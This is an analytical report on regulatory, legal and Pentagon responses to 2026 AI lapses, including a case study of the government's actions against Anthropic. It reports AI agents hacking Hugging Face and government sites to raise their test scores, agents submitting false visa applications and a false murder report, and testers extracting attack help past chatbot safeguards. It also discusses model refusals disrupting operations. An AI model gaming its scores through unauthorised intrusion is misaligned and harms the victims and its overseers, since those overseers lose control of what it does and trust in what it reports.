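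The most serious lapse of 2026 involved AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. In July, while OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face and broke into its servers to get data that would raise their test scores. Those figures come from a private plaintiff's complaint described in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). California says the attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the Russian trade site Sostav.

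OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a library of shared code, in May and entered Australian government websites in June. In September the Associated Press reported that the agents had probed US government websites and that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

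Anthropic had similar failures. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the company's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, according to a New York Times report cited by MeriTalk (2026). Infobae reported that one of the company's models sent the Philadelphia police a false murder report in July. That was potentially more serious than the visa applications, because it could have taken detectives away from a real case.

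Google's Gemini failed a government test along with its main rivals. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to get help with an attack from Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. All four showed some resistance, such as refusing requests or suspending accounts. But MeriTalk (2026) reports that the investigators got usable information from all of them in less than 12 hours of testing, and judged the resulting plans largely viable. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the companies. The test therefore doesn't show whose safeguards were worst, but it suggests that all four developers had the same weakness.

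### The FTC inquiry

The FTC opened its inquiry in the summer of 2026, according to a CBS report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). It is examining whether AI companies' conduct breaks the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. The agency confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, a day after six companies signed the White House Accord. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) calls it the first major American regulatory action after the reports of rogue AI. The inquiry began before the Accord, so it was not a response to the companies' promises, and signing did not end it.

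On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information, each more than 50 pages long. According to Infobae, the FTC asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesman said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not say whether OpenAI was among them.

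Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on the same day. It warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes in how it designs its models, and that it would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in these filings, so the warning is weak evidence that a heavy penalty is likely. But it shows that an investigation can hurt a company before any charge, since some investors may pay less for the shares.

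The FTC had announced no case against either company by early November, and it seems to have announced none since. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had told Reuters in September that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots cause. He also said that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. If he is right, developers can hardly blame the machine. Amodei's account of the Hugging Face attack seems to contradict him, since Amodei wrote that nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets. But both could be describing the same event, because an agent told to get the highest possible score may attack someone to get it.

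### Promises and a task force

The White House Accord has four points, mainly on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reads it as a decision to keep relying on self-regulation. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, so it covers the developers behind all the lapses described above.

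The companies and the administration gave the promises dates on 3 December, according to CNA (2026):

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
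| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Because the Accord is not legally binding, a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under it, though it might face one elsewhere. If a company told its customers that an outside auditor was checking its models when it had not hired one, the FTC could call that deception. The Accord could thus give the FTC something to enforce, but loosely worded commitments, such as to "aim to" hold a meeting, are very hard to violate.

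The officials who negotiated those dates belong to the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs are Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vance and Hegseth are members, according to Hindustan Times. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority, so it cannot fine anyone.

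Michael's department uses the models every day, and Ferguson's agency can sue the companies that make them. The two now share responsibility for a report to the president, which must cover both the risks of AI and the possible consequences of too much regulation. Ferguson may find it awkward to sue a company in the same month that he and Michael advise Trump on how to keep it ahead of China. But Michael can also tell him about failures that the FTC would otherwise never learn of.

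The task force's first action, in October, was to order AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the order as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the firms. The task force's leaders warned that delay and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but they did not state a penalty. The task force then formally adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Michael is building the reporting system.

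The visa applications prompted the order. Clayton said that officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. He told an interviewer that Americans wanted to know the government was "the cop on the beat", but that it should not hold companies back. Washington was the victim in this case, and it responded within days of the news. That may not mean officials act faster when their own websites are the target, because the task force did not exist in July, when the agents attacked Hugging Face.

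By mid-November the administration had still not announced mandatory reporting rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. The title refers to a September remark by Trump dismissing fears of AI. That remark did not stop the FTC, led by his own appointee, from confirming its inquiry about two weeks later.

### The Justice Department, the Pentagon and Congress

The Justice Department could in principle prosecute a developer whose agents broke into computers, though proving intent would be hard. On 5 November it announced its own AI task force. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), prosecutors should notify the task force, when asked, before opening an AI investigation, seeking charges or settling a case. The task force's purposes include protecting American leadership in AI and advising on legislation that promotes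 innovation "without burdensome regulation".

A central group like this can prevent two offices from pursuing the same company in contradictory ways. It also lets a few senior officials stop a case before any judge or journalist knows about it. In Boeing's case, the public could read Judge O'Connor's objections because prosecutors had already filed a charge. If the task force talked a prosecutor out of investigating OpenAI, the public would have no such record. That doesn't mean the task force has done so, but it makes forbearance harder to detect.

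The Pentagon not only overlooked the lapses but kept buying from the companies involved. It signed its classified-network agreement with SpaceX, xAI's owner, about four months after the scandal over Grok's images. It added Grok and ChatGPT to its office portal on 31 August 2026, about seven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Approving software for sensitive data takes time, so the department had probably begun the work before the attack. It could still have delayed ChatGPT for a month or two and asked OpenAI what had changed. Perhaps it did ask privately and was satisfied with the answer.

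Members of Congress have mostly written letters and asked questions. Senator Warren wrote to the Pentagon about its AI contracts, and Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, had requested the GAO's tests. In January she becomes chair of the Senate committee on homeland security, which can hold hearings but cannot fine developers. She has promised that one of its first hearings will examine AI risks.

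### The states

California has gone furthest. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, ignored signs of trouble in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and misled the public about its safeguards. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that he also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation, saying it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, publicly available information and a few dozen redacted messages.

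OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that it said every major laboratory had identified. The objection has some merit, because Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations. But the allegedly obstructed subpoenas would explain why Bonta started with OpenAI, and *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that he is examining Anthropic too.

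The money at stake may be small. Bonta wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000. If it counted each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face as one violation, OpenAI would owe $1.75 million for that attack alone. The developer in the earlier invented example saved $200 million by cutting safety work, and a court would have to find 80,000 violations to cancel out that saving.

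Bonta also wants OpenAI to repay money that people and organisations lost, and a court order against its unfair practices. The order could matter much more than the penalty. A judge who required OpenAI to use strong safeguards in its tests, and to prove it was doing so, would be supervising its research in a way that no federal agency does.

Private groups are also suing in the same court. On 29 September, the day the companies signed the Accord, a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) asked San Francisco Superior Court to forbid OpenAI from entering computer systems without permission. It is not seeking damages. Its complaint relies on California's anti-hacking law and on AB 316, a state law that stops a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Federal hacking law has no such provision, which is one reason a case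 is easier to bring in California. LASST still has to show that it was entitled to sue, since the agents attacked Hugging Face, which is not part of the case. It says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

In November the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, according to Sostav. They want a halt to further AI development, which is far more than Bonta is asking for, and a judge is much less likely to grant it.

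Other states have concentrated on harm to ChatGPT's users. In June, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they had released a product they knew could harm consumers. On 14 October a group of eight states sued over harm to minors. Arizona is looking at agents, and its attorney general, Kris Mayes, said two days after California sued that her state had begun a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over apparent intrusions into banks. She would not name the other companies or the banks, according to a Reuters report carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, and the investigation may not lead to charges.

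### Britain, the European Union and Australia

Foreign regulators were quicker than American ones to investigate Grok's images. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). A company with revenue of £3 billion could therefore be fined £300 million, compared with $2,500 per violation in California.

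Ofcom has been slow to use that power. In October, nine months into its investigation, it said that it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had complied with the law. If it thinks X failed, it must send a provisional decision and let the company respond before it can impose a fine.

The investigation had some effect even without a fine. Ofcom found that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to restrict to adults, and X fixed the fault. The company behind Grok also blocked British users from generating or sharing pornography with the separate Grok app. These changes suggest that the threat of a large fine can work before a fine is imposed, but Ofcom did not say whether X and its sister company acted out of fear of a fine or because the changes were cheap.

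The European Commission was still investigating Grok in early December under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle argues that if regulators cannot enforce that law over images of child abuse, nobody should expect them to enforce it in more disputed cases. She also describes American pressure on European enforcement. Such pressure would be a form of protection that estimates of replacement time do not capture, because a government that values a champion can defend it abroad even if the government could easily do without the champion's products.

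Australia had a stronger reason to be angry, because OpenAI's agent entered Australian government systems. In June 2026 the agent, which was collecting public health data, got into three government websites and read private files containing general data about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the company noticed the breach in August and told the government in September by writing to a low-level public email address. The deputy prime minister had met Altman about a week before the email.

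OpenAI is not expected to be penalized. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The gap in the law would have protected any company whose agent did the same, but the government could have reported the hack itself. Officials may have thought it too small to report, since the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called it minor.

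Albanese instead decided to change the law. On 10 November he accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, according to HeadTopics. He promised mandatory incident reporting, a safety regulator that can impose significant penalties, and consideration of a new crime of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A parliamentary committee had already recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted developers that train models in Australia to give the country's security agencies early access to those models.

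The review recommends that companies that report promptly receive some protection from penalties. This addresses a problem that the American order ignores, which is that penalties can discourage reporting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer could hide a breach, that outsiders would have a 30% chance of discovering it, and that the fine would then be $10 million. Hiding the breach would cost the developer $3 million on average. If the fine were also $10 million when the developer reported the breach itself, it would have a financial reason to stay quiet. Reporting makes financial sense only if the fine for a reported breach is below $3 million. In the United States, a company that obeys the task force's order may be handing evidence to Bonta.

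### Comparing the record with the predictions

| Lapse | Harm | Authorities that could act, and whether they relied on the developer | What they did | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025, xAI (Grok) | Nazi propaganda in public | Pentagon: beginning to | Awarded xAI a contract on 14 July 2025 | No sanction, and the Pentagon uses Grok |
| Late 2025 and early 2026, xAI (Grok) | Sexual images of real people, including children | Ofcom and European Commission: no. Pentagon: partly | Ofcom and the Commission investigated; the Pentagon expanded its use of Grok | Investigations unresolved |
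| Spring 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | GAO testers obtained usable help with attacks | Congress: no | The GAO published its findings | Senate hearing planned |
| From April 2026, Anthropic | Breaches of three organisations | FTC: barely | Investigated | No case announced |
| May to August 2026, Anthropic | 20 incomplete visa applications | Super Intelligence Force: some members' departments. FTC: barely | The task force told Anthropic to help fix the damage and ordered all developers to report incidents; the FTC investigated | No penalty |
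| June 2026, OpenAI | Entry into Australian government websites | Australian government: little | Ordered a review and promised a regulator | No penalty, bill due in 2027 |
| July 2026, OpenAI | Attack on Hugging Face | Pentagon: yes. FTC: barely. California: no | The Pentagon added ChatGPT to its portal; the FTC investigated; California sued | Inquiry and lawsuit unresolved |
| Summer 2026, OpenAI | Probing of US government websites | Pentagon: yes. FTC: barely | The FTC demanded documents on security incidents | No case announced |
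| 2026, OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Alleged harm to users, including minors | State attorneys general: no | Florida and a group of eight states sued | Lawsuits unresolved |

The choice of sanctions is weak evidence about whether dependence protects developers. If it does, authorities that rely on a firm should choose sanctions that leave its product available. Washington's measures fit that prediction, since an order to report incidents takes nothing away from the Pentagon. But California's lawsuit would also leave ChatGPT available, even though the state has no military system to lose. Federal and state lawyers alike can rarely force a popular product offline.

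Washington's treatment of a supplier it has already replaced is more revealing. By autumn 2026, after its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work off Claude and was using ChatGPT more. If reliance were restraining the federal government, Anthropic should have been treated more harshly than OpenAI for similar lapses. But the FTC sent both companies demands of similar length, and the task force's order applied to every developer. The only hint of a difference is the demand for testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that difference disappears if OpenAI received one too. The FTC buys little from either company, so one would expect it to treat them equally.

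The prediction that independent authorities punish harder fits the evidence better in the United States than abroad. The FTC and California enforce broadly similar bans on unfair and deceptive business practices, and they began with much the same facts. California sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face, while the FTC was still collecting testimony. California also benefits economically from OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco and whose employees pay state taxes. If economic dependence were a powerful restraint, it should have held Bonta back too.

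An authority may need to be independent of a national champion to punish it severely, but independence isn't enough. Ofcom and the European Commission do not depend on Grok, but neither had punished X by early December. Australia depends little on OpenAI and imposed no penalty. An authority with no reason to be lenient can still take a year to act, or find that it has no law to use.

Grok's case contradicts the prediction that replaceable firms face punishment sooner. When the image scandal broke, the Pentagon already had Gemini on its office portal and ChatGPT was on the way, so Grok was probably among the easiest of the main American chatbots for the department to refuse. Yet it lost no federal business that anyone has reported, and it gained a place on both the portal and the classified networks.

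The earlier model of deterrence can explain this only if officials saw almost no benefit in punishing xAI. The Pentagon would have lost very little by refusing Grok, but officials would still have done nothing if they gave little weight to the victims, who were women and children on a social network, not soldiers. In that case, xAI escaped punishment because officials were indifferent, and a small software supplier would have escaped it just as easily.

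The prediction included an exception for faults that every supplier shares, which could cover the lapses involving agents. OpenAI says that every major laboratory has the problem, and the GAO got past the safeguards of all four chatbots it tried. The exception does not cover the leniency over the images, because that scandal concerned only Grok.

### Other explanations

The difference between California and the FTC may be mostly a matter of time. The FTC confirmed in March 2018 that it was investigating Facebook over Cambridge Analytica, and announced a $5 billion settlement 16 months later, in July 2019. On that schedule, an inquiry that began in the summer of 2026 would not look late until the end of 2027, so it is too early to call the FTC's silence forbearance.

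The Facebook settlement also shows that the FTC can be severe with a huge American company that had invoked competition with China, but the agency could demand so much money partly because Facebook had broken an earlier FTC order. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to be under such an order for safety failures. A first case would therefore most likely end in an order with little or no fine. Critics would probably read that as favouritism, although the statute would explain much of it.

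Party politics could explain why state officials acted and federal ones hesitated. Bonta is a Democrat, and a Democrat loses no support among his voters by suing a company close to the White House. Uthmeier, a Republican, sued OpenAI for Florida months earlier, but over harm to ChatGPT's users, while Bonta sued over agents that attacked other companies. Both parties evidently dislike chatbots that harm the public, but the two states known to have taken legal steps over the agents, California and Arizona, both have Democratic attorneys general. A Republican state's suit over the Hugging Face attack would be much better evidence than Florida's that party does not matter.

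A change in the law would help distinguish between the remaining explanations. If Australia passes its bill and a developer's agent breaks into another government website, the new regulator will have clear power to punish the developer and little reliance on it to discourage punishment. The American task force is due to report by mid-February 2027. If it recommends mandatory reporting and Congress attaches a penalty, the FTC or another agency will have to decide whether to impose it on a company whose models the Pentagon uses every day.

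## When Washington acted against a developer: Anthropic in 2026

The federal government took severe action against Anthropic twice in 2026. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even though Claude was then the only model it relied on for classified AI work. In June an export control order led Anthropic to switch off its newest model three days after releasing it. As far as the public knows, Washington did nothing as severe to any other American developer in 2025 or 2026, and neither measure followed a lapse that had hurt anyone.

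### What Anthropic refused

Intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, gives the fullest account of what followed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a top secret clearance. Throughout, the company's terms for the military barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and kills its targets without a person deciding. The terms allowed much else, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

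In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's office portal. The Pentagon demanded a clause making Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law did not anticipate. For instance, an agency may lawfully hold millions of scattered records that no team of analysts has time to combine but that a model could combine in an afternoon.

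The Pentagon answered that a supplier should have no say over lawful military operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception. He had good reason to dislike that offer, since an officer in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a software company to answer a call. If every supplier wrote its own list of forbidden uses, commanders would also have to remember which restrictions applied to which program.

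The immediate stakes were small, though. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was mostly about who would decide whether it could do so later.

### The ultimatum

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats contradict each other, because invoking the Act would treat as essential a product that the designation treats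 as too dangerous to use.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, having already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that did business with the military to do any business with Anthropic. A cloud provider that hosted Claude and also sold to the Pentagon would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

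Michael put the government's reasons in writing afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, leaving the Pentagon with a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude in active military operations that the contract clearly allowed, and that the company had taken the dispute to the press. On 3 March Hegseth signed two designations under separate laws. The next morning Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new draft of the contract.

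### Why one judge struck a designation down

Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. A company that makes this claim must show that the Constitution protects what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

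Lin relied largely on officials' own words in assessing their motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet Anthropic had kept the same two limits for about two years without the Pentagon calling them a security risk.

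The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly, and that officials angry about speech would not have kept negotiating. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the negotiations. Officials who feared sabotage were unlikely to be finishing a contract with the company they suspected, so she inferred that they wanted to punish Anthropic in public and then make a quiet deal. She also noted that the government now said Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever its contract allowed. If so, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company.

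The government's technical case against Claude narrowed during the lawsuit. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government stopped relying on the risk of a sudden shutdown and argued instead that a new version could be tampered with. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's opaque model.

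Congress wrote the law behind this designation in 2010 to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Lin held that it covers covert acts, and that openly insisting on a contract term is not one. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He did not tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, and Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, assessed the risk instead of the undersecretary for intelligence.

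Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. She objected to the penalties that went beyond an ordinary decision to change supplier.

### Why an appeals court upheld the other

Hegseth based the second designation on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged it in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. The military's need for AI counted against the developer. As the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology" in wartime.

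The same judges ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may sabotage software or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that manipulation had to be malicious, like the other acts on the list, but the majority disagreed. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates.

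The majority also worried about refusals. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The danger is real, but the one such case the government kept citing in California involved a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

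The majority agreed that the Constitution protected Anthropic's statements and that the designation hurt the company, but found "no causal connection" between the statements and the designation. In its view, Hegseth acted because the contract talks had failed. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond, and that the Iran war, which began within days of the dispute, justified acting quickly.

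| | Designation under the 2010 law | Designation under the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Risk that the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Sabotage or other manipulation |
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes | No |
| Why Hegseth acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because contract talks failed |
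| Result | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld, 25 September |

The different wording of the two laws explains part of the conflict, but the courts also reached opposite conclusions about why Hegseth signed the two documents on the same day. He could have been angry about both the refusal and the publicity. Neither court found that he was responding to a safety lapse.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply chain risk too. The comparison is imperfect because the Pentagon would know about the company's refusal in advance, whereas a model might refuse a task without warning. But the Pentagon could have avoided that risk by dropping Claude. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department chose a rarely used statute over ordinary procurement channels. The government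 said in California that ordinary methods would not deal with Claude inside subcontractors' products. Lin answered that existing rules already restrict the use of barred subcontractors.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had criticised Hegseth's decision, while Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao's description fits every large language model, so it is no reason for the Pentagon to fear Claude more than the models that replaced it.

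On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials supported the request. They made the national champion argument on behalf of a company the government had blacklisted, saying that Anthropic's position strengthens America's global lead in AI (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026).

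The Trump administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance. Full courts rarely agree to rehear cases, but Morse thinks the full D.C. Circuit probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

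### The Fable 5 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It was adapted from Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. On 12 June the government issued an export control directive that blocked foreigners and non-citizens from using Fable 5, according to Wang and Gewirtz. Anthropic then disabled the model for everybody, probably because it could not easily check each online customer's citizenship.

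The reported reasons for the directive included the risk of a "jailbreak", a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and the risk that foreign adversaries would gain access. If officials mainly feared jailbreaks, they were responding to weak safeguards, but excluding foreigners is a poor remedy because an American criminal can jailbreak a model too. If they mainly feared adversaries, excluding foreigners makes sense, and export controls are the usual tool for keeping a strategic technology from a rival. The two fears could also be connected, because a hostile intelligence service may be the user best able to exploit a jailbreak.

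Officials reportedly asked OpenAI to limit who could use its next model, which suggests they wanted to control a strategic asset. The unreleased model could not have failed anyone, and OpenAI had not refused the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI and Anthropic faced similar pressure despite very different relations with the government, although OpenAI received a request before release and Anthropic received an order afterwards.

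The way access resumed fits the same reading. The government first let Anthropic restore a version of Mythos to some users while negotiations over Fable 5 continued. An official punishing a lapse would normally ask the company to fix the fault and then let all its customers return. Choosing which customers may return is closer to how governments license weapons exports.

So the directive was probably not a punishment, though it deprived Anthropic of the use of a new product. Officials also showed that they will block a release when they think a model is dangerous enough. The directive alone would have done the government little harm, because American users, including its own agencies, could have kept the model. That harm grew only when Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone.

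### How quickly the government replaced Claude

OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, but the Pentagon took months to move its work away from Anthropic.

| What happened | Time after the break on 27 February |
|---|---|
| OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon | Hours |
| The Treasury removed Claude from its systems | About a week |
| Eight companies agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks | Two months |
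| The Pentagon's own deadline for removing Claude passed | Six months |
| Michael said 90% of the classified work had moved | About six months |

Civilian agencies moved fastest. The federal personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and a contractor working for the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competing model. But three days after the order, the health department was still telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so it had started cutting Claude off without knowing what it would lose.

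Hegseth was right in February that he had other suppliers, but wrong if he thought they could take over at once. The Pentagon missed its own 180-day deadline. Lin's preliminary order in March may have slowed the transition by suspending the measures she later struck down, although the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout.

The military kept using Anthropic's models during the phase-out, although it had called the company hostile. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) summarises a CNBC report that the military used them to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. This did not sway the D.C. Circuit, which found that the government's continuing work with Anthropic was limited.

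The government treated Mythos better than Claude. Anthropic announced in April that it would deploy the model for defensive cybersecurity, and offered national security agencies free help. On 17 April, six weeks after the designation, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. Around then, according to news reports cited in Lin's order, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. Michael said in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair weaknesses in software. No other supplier seems to have offered an equivalent at the time, since officials would otherwise have had little reason to make an exception for a company they had just blacklisted.

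The dependence view predicted such exceptions and can also explain the phase-out. In the earlier invented figures, a sudden ban would cost $600 million if replacement took six months, which is more than the $500 million benefit of punishing the developer. Six months' notice would avoid most of that loss.

But the dependence view also predicts that a government will hesitate before punishing a supplier it cannot quickly replace. Trump, however, acted 73 minutes before his own defence secretary's deadline. Officials may have overestimated how ready Anthropic's rivals were, or cared enough about the principle to accept the loss. Their reliance on Claude affected how they cut Anthropic off and how long they kept using the model, but it did not stop them.

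### A record stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, while the designation under the 2018 law was in force. According to Ghaffary and Forgash (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma*, the company had sought up to $64.4 billion from the public and $26 billion from a private placement, and investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available. The shares opened at $111.50, above the offer price of $83, and closed at $97.17.

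The next day, with the shares at about $87 before the market opened, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, complained that it was "maybe not the day to be on CNBC". So a supporter of the administration was worried that the Pentagon was hurting a large American company. But the shares were already falling, and investors had other reasons to sell. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that revenue growth had slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and that the company had gone from an operating profit to a loss.

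Losing the Pentagon contract gave investors little reason to worry, because it was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.12% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion. The risk of losing other customers was far larger. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. Most of that risk came from Trump's and Hegseth's orders that other agencies and companies abandon Anthropic. Lin blocked those orders in March.

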